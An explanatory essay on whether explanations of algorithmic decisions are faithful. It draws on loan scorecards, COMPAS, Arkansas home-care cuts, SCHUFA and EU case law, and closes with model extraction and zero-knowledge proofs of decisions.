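A lender can publish its scorecard, use it for every application, and still refuse people for reasons that aren't on it, because the scorecard is only one step between the application form and the decision.

### One application, step by step

Applicant 2 meets all four conditions on the loan scorecard and should score 100. The decision depends on eight things, and most of them can go wrong:

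1. Data entry: a clerk copies the form into a computer. If the clerk wrongly records a missed payment, the score drops to 60.
2. Computed inputs: software turns raw facts into conditions. "Low card use" might mean owing less than 30 percent of one's credit limit. If the limit of one card is missing, the percentage comes out too high and the applicant loses 30 points.
3. Program code: a programmer turns the table of points into software. Typing 3 instead of 30 for low card use takes 27 points from everyone who meets that condition.
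4. Written model: this is the table of points itself.
5. Cutoff: if the software approves scores "above 60" instead of "60 or more", it refuses everyone with exactly 60.
6. Added rules: the lender may refuse some people whatever their score.
7. Human decision: a loan officer may overrule the result.
8. Later changes: the lender may revise the points next month, while the program that writes the letters still uses the old ones.

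Applicant 2's 100 points are well above the cutoff, so none of the first three mistakes would lead to a refusal on its own. But the first two together would leave only 30 points, and the loan would be refused. A wrongly recorded missed payment combined with the wrong cutoff would also lead to a refusal, although neither would do so alone.

Added rules can change the decision even if nobody makes a mistake. Take the earlier example of software that refuses anyone whose address it can't confirm. Let $s(x)$ be the score, and let $a$ be 1 if the address is confirmed and 0 if not. The system approves an applicant if

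$$s(x) \ge 60 \quad\text{and}\quad a = 1 .$$

For Applicant 2, who has just moved, $a = 0$. The list of points still explains the score of 100 perfectly, but not the refusal. The unconfirmed address is the only sufficient reason for the refusal and the only flip set, so no change to the four scorecard inputs would reverse it.

A letter based on the scorecard alone could be badly wrong. Suppose a program picks the main reason by comparing the applicant's points with the earlier averages for all applicants. Applicant 2 is above average on every factor, so there is no shortfall to report. If the program must give a reason anyway, it will choose the factor with the smallest lead, the steady job at 4 points. The lender would then tell someone with a steady job that employment was the main reason for the refusal.

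The address rule also changes the reasons for decisions that it doesn't reverse. On the scorecard, a clean record and low card use are enough to guarantee approval, but in the deployed system the applicant also needs a confirmed address. So every approval has a reason that the written model leaves out.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the system follows. Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware involved. Creel argues that one can have any of these without the others.

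Publishing the loan scorecard gives applicants functional transparency about the score. They would need to understand the code to find that it tests for "above 60", and to see the record of their own case to find the clerk's mistake.

Creel's examples come mostly from science. In one, cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison revealed coding errors that the field hadn't known about and couldn't have found from the model alone.

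Her example of a data problem is a criminal risk score that counts earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the score has the same bias. Neither the algorithm nor the code shows this, because the bias comes from how the police collected the data.

Creel also discusses "kludges", local fixes that programmers add without a theoretical reason, just to make a program work. A climate model may seem to follow a tidy algorithm when its kludges have changed what it computes. The lender's address rule has a similar effect on the scorecard, though the lender presumably has a reason for it. Creel's distinction is about computation, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who overrules the software.

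### Wrong inputs: COMPAS

COMPAS, a secret score for predicting reoffending, takes up to 137 inputs from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that so many entries make mistakes almost unavoidable, and that even a 1 percent error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire.

That is an overstatement. If each entry had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the share of people with at least one error would be

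$$1 - 0.99^{137} \approx 75\% ,$$

and about 40 percent would have two or more. The 1 percent is also hypothetical, not a measured rate. But the basic point is right, because with only four inputs, as on the loan scorecard, the share would be about 4 percent.

Rudin and colleagues then looked for suspicious scores in data from Broward County, Florida. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges scored 1 out of 10 for risk of violent crime, the lowest possible score. Several others with long records also scored 1 or 2. These low scores may be due to data errors, but Rudin and colleagues say they can't tell because the formula is secret. Their own analysis suggests another explanation, that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history.

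Other errors are better documented. Rudin and colleagues cite people whose COMPAS scores were wrong because their criminal records were wrong, and who could not correct them after the decision. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, mentions a Mr Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of an incorrect score. Bao, Zhou and colleagues found that the datasets behind pretrial risk scores can contain many measurement biases and errors.

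A readable model doesn't prevent data-entry errors. California used a very simple scoring system to help decide whom to release before trial. Someone mistyped part of a defendant's criminal history, making it look much shorter than it was. The defendant was released and murdered a bystander. An explanation such as "low risk because of a short criminal record" would have correctly described the calculation, but the record was wrong. Anyone who checked the score by hand against the true record could have found the error.

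COMPAS may also differ from its documentation. The published formula subtracts a fixed amount for each year of a defendant's age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest, so age should account for the differences between them. If the documentation were right, these scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

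The lowest scores at each age fall along a bent line, not a straight one. The general score drops by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 per year from there to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the documentation is misleading. Their test assumes that, at nearly every age, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every other part of the score. They couldn't check this fully because they had none of the questionnaire answers about education, work and drug use.

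The shape of this line matters to the dispute over whether COMPAS depends on race. In its 2016 analysis, ProPublica divided people into three broad age groups, so it may have mistaken part of the effect of age for an effect of race. Nobody pointed out this problem for nearly four years, and only the company can confirm it.

### Wrong code: home care in Arkansas

Until the end of 2015, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people should get under a public programme. On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide instead. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

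Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people affected by the change, reports that a state review found that 47 percent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had their care cut. One of them was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week, according to the group's *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Legal Aid represented Jacobs in a lawsuit against the department.

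The algorithm was a long series of rules, much like a large decision tree, that took up 16 printed pages, so it was not a black box in the technical sense. But the programme's director and senior staff testified that they didn't understand it, couldn't explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could.

At the trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, worked out which group Jacobs belonged in. His answer exposed a fault in the state's software, which had placed her in a less severe group than it should have.

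This is the clearest case in which having rules to follow helped someone find a fault. Fries could apply the rules to one person and compare the result with the software's. But finding the fault took almost ten months, a lawsuit and the inventor of the algorithm. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the court awarded legal fees of $75,780 for 378.9 hours of work, half of what Jacobs's lawyers had requested. That covers the whole case, not only the search for errors.

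Checking one person's case also doesn't reveal every fault. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that the system failed to account properly for the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, and that only a careful examination of the code and its documentation during the litigation uncovered this.

Cerebral palsy and diabetes seem to have involved different problems. For cerebral palsy, the software vendor admitted a coding error. For diabetes, the vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left the condition out. Fries estimated that the omission harmed about 19 percent of beneficiaries, but he didn't consider it an error, since New York used the same version. The AI Now Institute instead describes a failure of the underlying framework to identify both conditions, along with several coding errors.

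Whether the diabetes problem counts as wrong code therefore depends on which version was the written model. If Arkansas had adopted the version without diabetes, the software worked as intended and the state had chosen a worse rule. Checking whether software follows a written model requires first establishing which document is the model.

Even if Jacobs had been placed in the correct group, that would not have fully explained why Jacobs got 35 hours. The department set the number of hours for each group itself, and Legal Aid of Arkansas says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set them.

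The federal judge left the algorithm in place. According to the judgment, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Jacobs lost her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards but won her claim about notice, so the state had to explain in writing the specific reasons for a cut. Seven other beneficiaries then sued in a state court, which barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm to allocate hours until it had properly adopted the rule, because the public notice hadn't explained what was changing. The department dates that ruling to 14 May 2018, more than 28 months after the algorithm came into use.

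### Added rules: Hyundai Capital

A credit score often feeds into a second set of rules, which make the decision. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *A Submodular Optimization Approach to Accountable Loan Approval*, describe how this works at Hyundai Capital Services, a Korean lender where most of them worked.

Hyundai approves a loan unless one of its refusal rules applies. The first rules come from regulation and company policy, such as refusing anyone currently behind on payments. The rest each combine up to four facts about the customer, which can include credit scores. An example in the paper has 100 refusal rules. The lender can therefore refuse someone with an excellent credit score, and a full explanation of the score would not include the reason.

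A computer program now builds this list. The company started with 1,656 possible inputs and cut them to 358, partly by removing those it couldn't justify to a refused customer, such as how people used its website. There are hundreds of millions of ways to choose four of these inputs, so the program generates about 50,000 promising rules, then repeatedly adds to the list the one that best identifies bad loans without refusing too much business.

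Each rule is easy to read, and because they all lead to refusal, an applicant who matches any one of them is refused. But a condition such as "credit score below 457" is only as clear as the score itself, and lenders increasingly calculate scores with complex machine-learning models. This is a milder form of the problem that arises when neural networks supply inputs to a scorecard. The list also doesn't cover how much an approved customer can borrow or at what interest rate, because Hyundai sets those by separate rules.

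From August to October 2021, Hyundai tested the new list alongside the old one and approved anyone who passed either list. During those months, a rule on the old list no longer guaranteed a refusal, even if it appeared word for word in the lender's manual. A faithful explanation of a refusal had to show that the applicant had failed both lists.

The test also shows that a readable reason can be a poor one. Of the customers whom only the new list approved, 2.58 percent had a bad loan within a year, compared with 3.83 percent of those approved by the old list. Under the old system, the lender would have refused this safer group and could have given each customer a faithful reason.

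Hyundai now retrains the list on newer data every three months and checks whether to replace the current version. Two people with identical finances who apply a few months apart could therefore get different decisions, and an explanation based on the wrong version could be false for either of them.

Lee and colleagues say that clear rules made it easier for analysts to review the system. But analysts could not have learned of at least one problem from the rules. Monitoring of customers' repayments showed that delinquency had risen by 2 percentage points among those with credit scores below 700, even though it had fallen overall. Hyundai responded by combining rules from separate searches, some of which used the traditional scores.

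### Human override: bail in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate risk, the default became release without money bail, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason. From 2013 the state used the Public Safety Assessment, a score that anyone can work out by hand by adding up points for nine factors, such as age and previous convictions.

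In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in the state. The law significantly changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the number of people released. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

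When a judge keeps a defendant in jail against the recommendation, the score explains the recommendation but not the judge's decision. The judge may have a good reason, such as knowing about a threat to a witness, which none of the nine factors cover, or a bad one, as Albright's comparison suggests. The nine factors and their points would be the same in either case.

The written recommendation helped researchers, who could compare it with what judges did. A black box's recommendation would have been equally useful if someone had recorded it, so the simplicity of the score mattered little. Measuring the effects took years of court records.

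### Results that nobody read off the rule

Sometimes a system follows its written rule and still surprises the people who wrote it. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that the list included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 medical residents. Residents are doctors in training, and many were treating Covid-19 patients.

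*This Is the Stanford Vaccine Algorithm That Left Out Frontline Doctors* (Eileen Guo and Karen Hao, *MIT Technology Review*, 2020) describes the formula, a scorecard that people could write by hand, without machine learning. Staff got up to 3.48 points based on their age, their job and state health guidelines. Job points depended partly on how common Covid-19 was among staff in the same role or department, but not on whether someone treated infected patients.

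Residents lost out because most of them were neither old nor very young, and because they moved between departments and had no fixed location to enter into the calculation. The formula had no rule that put them last, so predicting this result required knowing both the formula and the staff records. Stanford could have found the problem more easily by applying the formula to its staff list and counting the residents selected before it offered anyone a dose.

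Residents noticed the problem from the list of names rather than the formula, and protested within days. The formula's simplicity then helped people work out what had gone wrong, but parts of it remained unclear. It counted infections among staff in two ways, and the outside experts whom Guo and Hao consulted couldn't tell how they differed.

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the City of Amsterdam, the model was trained on past cases and used 15 pieces of data, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. A flag didn't mean rejection, but investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

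Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to be readable. In its basic form, it resembles a scorecard in which each input has a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) .$$

One can plot each curve $f_j$ and see how much any value of that input adds to the score.

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, says early tests showed ethnic bias, so the city adjusted the model. The city also brought in academics and consultants, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the approach. But when the city tried it on real applications, the model still showed biases, including one against women, and worked no better than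 the city's caseworkers, so the city scrapped it.

How can a model do well in tests and badly in a pilot if its curves haven't changed? Suppose a rule flags everyone who leaves the question about rent blank. In the test data, 10 percent of honest men and 10 percent of honest women do this, so the rule wrongly flags both groups equally often. In the pilot, the figure is still 10 percent for men but 20 percent for women, perhaps because more of them live with relatives. The rule now wrongly flags women twice as often. Each flag has the same faithful explanation as before, and nobody could have found the difference by reading the rule. (This is an invented example, and the actual cause in Amsterdam may have been different.)

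The city found this fault by measuring results for different groups in a pilot, and readability contributed little. This was still a better outcome than in Arkansas, where the state cut people's care before finding the errors.

### Is the explanation to blame?

A defender of readable models can reply that these are failures of engineering and management, not of the models' explanations. Someone in California mistyped a criminal record, a vendor in Arkansas made a coding error, and judges in Kentucky made their own decisions. A black box could have had the same problems, so they are no reason to prefer one.

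The reply is right about the written model, but people want to know why they were refused a loan or lost hours of care. A lender that answers with the scorecard is making a claim about the whole deployed system. If loan officers overrule the scorecard in one case out of ten, it matches only 90 percent of the actual decisions. The scorecard is then something like a surrogate for the system, and Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to it.

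The lender can fix this by recording which step settled each case and basing the letter on that step, a remedy that isn't available for a true surrogate. Applicant 2's letter would then mention the address, and an applicant refused by a loan officer would get the officer's reasons. But this requires good records of the whole process, which a readable scorecard doesn't provide.

A readable model does make the software easier to test. The lender can run all sixteen kinds of applicant through its program and compare the results with the table of points. This would reveal the 3 typed instead of 30 and the cutoff of "above 60". Without a rule that people can work through, the lender would need a second, independent program for comparison, as the cosmologists had.

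However, this test can miss faults. If all sixteen test applicants have confirmed addresses, the address rule never applies and the software passes. The test also can't detect when a clerk mistypes a payment record or an officer overrules the score. These faults depend on facts outside the written model, so even a careful reader of the scorecard wouldn't know to look for them.

It also matters whether the people affected can compare their result with anything. Stanford's residents could see who else was on the list, and people in Arkansas knew how many hours of care they had received before. Applicant 2 sees only one refusal and a letter that gives employment as the reason. That reason is plainly odd to someone with a steady job, but nothing in the letter suggests that the problem is the address.

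## How can an outsider check the reasons given?

So far we have tested explanations against models that we could read. An applicant who is refused a loan usually has only a letter and the facts of their own case, which makes it easier for a lender to give false reasons.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he blames something else that is true of the person, such as their white shoes. The person can confirm that their shoes are white and that they didn't get in, but not that white shoes always keep people out, which the guarantee test requires.

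### Inventing a reason for one person

The company divides its inputs into those it is willing to mention and those it wants to hide. It then takes three steps:

1. Make the decision, using all the inputs.
2. Make up a second model that uses only the mentionable inputs and gives this person the same decision.
3. Send the person an explanation of the second model.

A suitable second model always exists, because it has to match the real one in only one case. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 ways to assign decisions to the sixteen kinds of applicant, and for any given applicant, exactly half of them result in a refusal. The second step is especially easy with decision trees. Wherever the real tree tests a hidden input, the company removes the test and keeps the branch that this person would follow. The result is still an ordinary decision tree, and the person's path through it looks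 ordinary too.

Suppose our lender keeps its scorecard secret and also deducts 20 points from everyone over age 60. Applicant 3 is 62 and has a clean record and a long history, but high card use and no steady job. Applicant 3 gets 60 points on the scorecard, enough for approval, but the secret deduction leaves 40. The lender writes, "We refused you because you have high card use and no steady job." This explanation would be correct if the cutoff were 70 and age didn't count, and Applicant 3 can't tell that neither is true.

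To expose the lie, someone has to find an approved applicant with high card use and no steady job. On the real scorecard, such a person can reach 60 points only with a clean record and a long history. So only the approval of a younger person who matches Applicant 3 on all four facts would contradict the letter. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people who match in this way but get different decisions an incoherent pair. They prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if its decisions depend on hidden inputs.

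Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers and treated four of the 24 inputs as hidden. They replaced a customer's hidden values with those of another real customer and checked whether the decision changed:

| Hidden input replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs to test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
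| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The numbers in the last column seem too high. If each pair had an independent 4.25 percent chance of revealing a contradiction, 107 pairs would be enough, not 160. But few people could submit even 107 pairs of loan applications, and a company can block anyone who tries. Also, finding no contradiction doesn't prove there is none.

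A contradiction proves that the stated reason was incomplete, but not that the lender discriminated. Two people with the same four facts could get different decisions because the lender couldn't confirm one person's address.

The lie works because the lender can invent a new model for each applicant. If it had published one scorecard for everyone, Applicant 3 could add up 60 points, see that this meets the cutoff of 60, and know without finding a second applicant that the scorecard doesn't explain the refusal. This seems to me a stronger argument for publishing a model than the hope that people will understand it better.

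### What European law requires

In Austria, a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. When she asked for more information, the bureau argued that its method was a trade secret.

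In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Because of the word "actually", a company can't satisfy the ruling by describing its documented model if some other process produced the result. The CJEU applied this to the puzzling score. If the bureau had given the phone company a different assessment, it had to explain how it arrived at that one.

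However, the ruling covers only automated decisions, and the bureau had to explain only its own assessment, not any further rules the phone company might have. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score largely determines whether a company agrees to a contract. This rule may therefore not apply when a loan officer gives serious weight to other information.

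The CJEU also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The four lines of our scorecard might well meet that standard, though a printout of 10,000 weights presumably would not. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. That would satisfy our change test but not the computation test, because models that compute their results differently can still respond identically to every change.

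An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that the woman needed her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check whether this information was true, the expert also wanted the bureau to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have searched the list for contradictions, but it would probably have contained other people's data.

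The CJEU didn't require the list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle the question in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access to trade secrets. A company may therefore be able to keep its formula from a customer, but not from the officials. The CJEU asked the officials to balance the interests involved but didn't tell them to rerun the calculation, although they could with the formula and the data.

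Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a further right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already grant one. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a loan, this would be the lender, not the credit bureau. The right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so Article 86 comes closer to covering the deployed system. But the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it may apply to a scorecard learned from data but not to an identical one written by hand.

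### What people can recompute from SCHUFA

Germany's SCHUFA score is a large test of what publication achieves. SCHUFA lists the twelve criteria:

- payment defaults
- the ages of the oldest bank contract, the oldest credit card, the current address and the newest revolving credit line (four criteria)
- recent inquiries and transactions for bank accounts and credit cards
- recent inquiries from outside banking
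- instalment loans taken out in the past year, and the longest remaining term of all instalment loans (two criteria)
- credit status
- a property loan
- an identity check.

The points are public too. SCHUFA gives 99 points for zero or one inquiry from outside banking in the past twelve months, 71 for two, and 0 for four or more. Several inquiries within 28 days count as one. If two online shops check a customer's credit two months apart, the customer can predict that the second check will lower the score by 28 points, and then see whether it does.

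The data behind a score is harder to check than the addition of the points. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, describes complaints from March to May 2026. One man disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He said that SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he paid for an official certificate, and that it didn't tell him where the data came from. Even if he had added up his points correctly, an error in that entry could have made his score wrong.

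Another man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. The published list partly explains this, because none of the twelve criteria measures savings. His complaint is about whether the score is sensible, not whether its explanation is faithful.

Other people complained that their rating fell when SCHUFA switched to the new score, and that nobody could tell them why. The published points can't answer this question. SCHUFA describes the data behind its older industry scores only in broad categories, such as credit use and length of credit history, without points. The difference between a score that people can recompute and one that they can't is itself impossible to recompute. (The federation picked out particularly striking cases, so they don't show how common any of these problems are.)

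Checking the total doesn't tell someone what a company did with it. SCHUFA states that each company decides for itself whether to go ahead with a transaction. SCHUFA also runs separate analyses to help companies prevent fraud. The check also doesn't cover the separate mortgage score or the additional data for large customers.

German law now requires more disclosure. According to vzbv, the new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act provides the first comprehensive legal basis for credit scoring from November 2026. Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that since 20 November the bureau has had to disclose which factors influence its score most. As with reason codes in the United States, which factors those are can depend on the baseline. vzbv still wants to know whether the law covers all external credit scores, and how people will learn how a score affected their application for a loan or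 a phone contract.

ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was also still examining how much SCHUFA had been required to tell people about how it calculated their scores.

### Explanations that give the model away

Companies have reasons to keep a model secret. Competitors might copy it, and applicants might learn to manipulate its inputs. But every faithful explanation reveals a part of the model, and someone who collects enough of them can rebuild it.

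Without explanations, a person who wanted to copy the loan scorecard's decisions would need to submit all sixteen kinds of application. If the lender gives a sufficient reason each time, seven well-chosen applications are enough, because three reasons for approval and four for refusal cover all sixteen kinds. For example, Applicant 1's reason, high card use and a short history, reveals the decision for all four kinds of applicant who have both.

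Counterfactuals reveal information in a different way, by giving a copier two decisions from one application. If the lender tells Applicant 1 that a long history would have led to approval, the copier learns one decision on each side of the cutoff. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used this to attack a neural network. They sent it cases, collected its predictions and counterfactuals, and trained a copy on both. Because each counterfactual has the opposite outcome from its original case, the copy is trained on plenty of examples of each outcome. On data about income, reoffending and credit defaults, they obtained accurate copies with few queries.

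### Faithful reasons with extra conditions

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to give faithful reasons that reveal as little of the model as possible. Although Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models, she helped design this way of hiding them. The concern is that companies will otherwise choose black boxes to protect their investment.

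The FaithfulDefense method works on rule sets in which any rule that fires leads to the unfavourable decision. It builds an explanation from the rule that fired and a few other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "refuse anyone with an income below $5,000", the explanation might be "an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or less". Anyone who meets both conditions would indeed be refused, but the applicant doesn't learn that the lender also refuses older people with that income.

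The program chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few past cases as possible. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but a greedy method approximates it by repeatedly adding the condition that excludes the most remaining cases. This method always excludes at least 63 percent as many cases as the best choice would, and it usually took less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the program reuses it so the new letter reveals nothing more.

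Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, with up to three extra conditions. They used three kinds of attacker, each of whom could submit 2,000 applications. The explanations covered fewer of the refused cases than the original rules or randomly chosen extra conditions. On two datasets, attackers usually ended up with worse copies, sometimes about as bad as if they had received no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset.

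They also checked whether the explanations correctly predicted refusals. Their explanations never marked an approved person as refused, while rules from LIME did so for 19.8, 15.7 and 3.3 percent of approved people in the three datasets. LIME still protected the model slightly better in some of the longer attacks. An attacker can build a faithful explanation directly into a copy of the model, but doing this with an explanation that may be wrong is risky.

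Are the longer explanations faithful? Zhong and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that fired. They argue that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be an actual rule.

This isn't convincing, because the lender didn't use the split rules. The longer explanation passes the guarantee test, but it misdescribes the computation by including a condition the rule never checked.

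Extra conditions in an explanation can also mislead people about what to change. Suppose the lender refuses Applicant 1 under the rule "high card use and a short history" but adds "no steady job" to the explanation. Applicant 1 may look for a job, which won't help. Zhong and colleagues list improving one's situation among the benefits of faithful explanations, but extra conditions make this harder. Lenders in the United States may name only factors they scored, so citing a condition from outside the model could also be unlawful.

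The extra conditions that protect the model from copying also make lies harder to catch. "High card use and a short history" applies to four of the sixteen kinds of applicant, and approving any of them would contradict it. If the lender adds the clean record and the missing job, the explanation applies only to people exactly like Applicant 1, and only approving one of them would contradict it.

### Five ways to check

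Outsiders can do more than compare letters, especially if the lender or a regulator cooperates:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | The stated inputs and published points give this total | False inputs, rules outside the scorecard |
| Submit altered applications | How the whole system responds to those changes | Changes that nobody tried, revisions between applications |
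| Replay logged decisions | The stored program and inputs give the recorded output | False inputs, cases missing from the log |
| Inspect the code | Which rules the program contains, even those that rarely apply | Which program ran, data errors, human overrides |
| Verify a cryptographic proof | A fixed secret model gives this output for these inputs | False inputs, anything that happens after the output |

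The lender refused Applicant 2 because it couldn't confirm the address. Applicant 2 can recompute the score, which is 100, and see that the scorecard can't be the reason for the refusal, but this doesn't reveal the actual reason.

A second application from a confirmed address would reveal the answer, because it tests the whole deployed system. But a live test can change the case being tested. A new credit application may lead to another inquiry at a credit bureau, and at SCHUFA further inquiries can lower the score. Lying on a loan application can also be illegal, so people can't freely invent the facts they want to vary.

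Replaying a decision requires a log of the inputs, the version of the program, the result of each step and the final decision. An auditor runs the same version on the same inputs and compares the results with the log. For Applicant 2, the log would show that the scorecard produced an approval and that the address rule reversed it. A lender that regularly replaces its rules, as Hyundai Capital does, has to keep the old versions. But if a clerk entered a missed payment by mistake, the replay will use the same wrong input and won't reveal the error.

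An auditor who inspects the code can find the address rule before it affects anyone, as well as programming mistakes like those in Arkansas's home-care software. The auditor still needs evidence that the lender ran the code it handed over.

### Proving a decision without revealing the model

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptography might make remote explanations provable. One way is to combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof.

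A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Let $w$ be the scorecard's points and cutoff, and $r$ a long random number. The lender computes

$$c = \mathrm{Com}(w, r)$$

and publishes $c$ before anyone applies. Nobody can work out the scorecard from $c$, and the lender can't later pretend that $c$ stood for a different scorecard.

When the lender makes a decision $y$ about an applicant with inputs $x$, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

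$$\text{the lender knows } w \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c = \mathrm{Com}(w, r) \ \text{ and } \ f_w(x) = y ,$$

where $f_w$ is the decision procedure with those points and that cutoff. The applicant's software can check the proof without learning the points. A lender has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. Such proofs are fairly cheap for a scorecard, but take far more computation for a large neural network.

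This would stop the lie to Applicant 3 if everyone sees the same $c$ and $x$ contains only the four stated facts. The committed scorecard approves Applicant 3, so the lender can't prove a refusal. The lender could instead commit to a scorecard with a cutoff of 70, but it would then also have to refuse younger people with the same facts. If it could publish a separate $c$ for each applicant, it could commit to a new invented model every time, and all its proofs would be valid.

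The proof shows that a secret model produced the output, but not why. For a scorecard, the lender can prove a reason as well. High card use and a short history guarantee a refusal if the remaining two conditions can't add up to the cutoff $T$:

$$w_{\text{record}} + w_{\text{job}} < T .$$

In this example, the condition is 40 + 10 < 60, and the lender can prove that it holds without revealing any of the three numbers. Proving a reason can be much harder when the rule list is long.

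Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the conflict between explanation and secrecy, because they hide only the numbers behind a reason. The applicant still learns the reason itself, and seven reasons would reveal all the loan scorecard's decisions, with or without proofs.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the inputs are correct. If a clerk has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the lender can still prove that it applied its scorecard correctly to that record. Applicants can notice the error if they see the inputs, but an input such as "high card use" may come from a calculation that they can't check. Even when the inputs are correct, the proof doesn't show that the points are fair or that they predict who will repay.

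Finally, the lender may not follow the scorecard's output. Applicant 2 could receive a valid proof that the output is an approval, along with a letter refusing the loan. That would show that something other than the scorecard decided the case. The lender could extend the commitment to its address rule and prove that step too, but it can't do the same for a loan officer's judgement.
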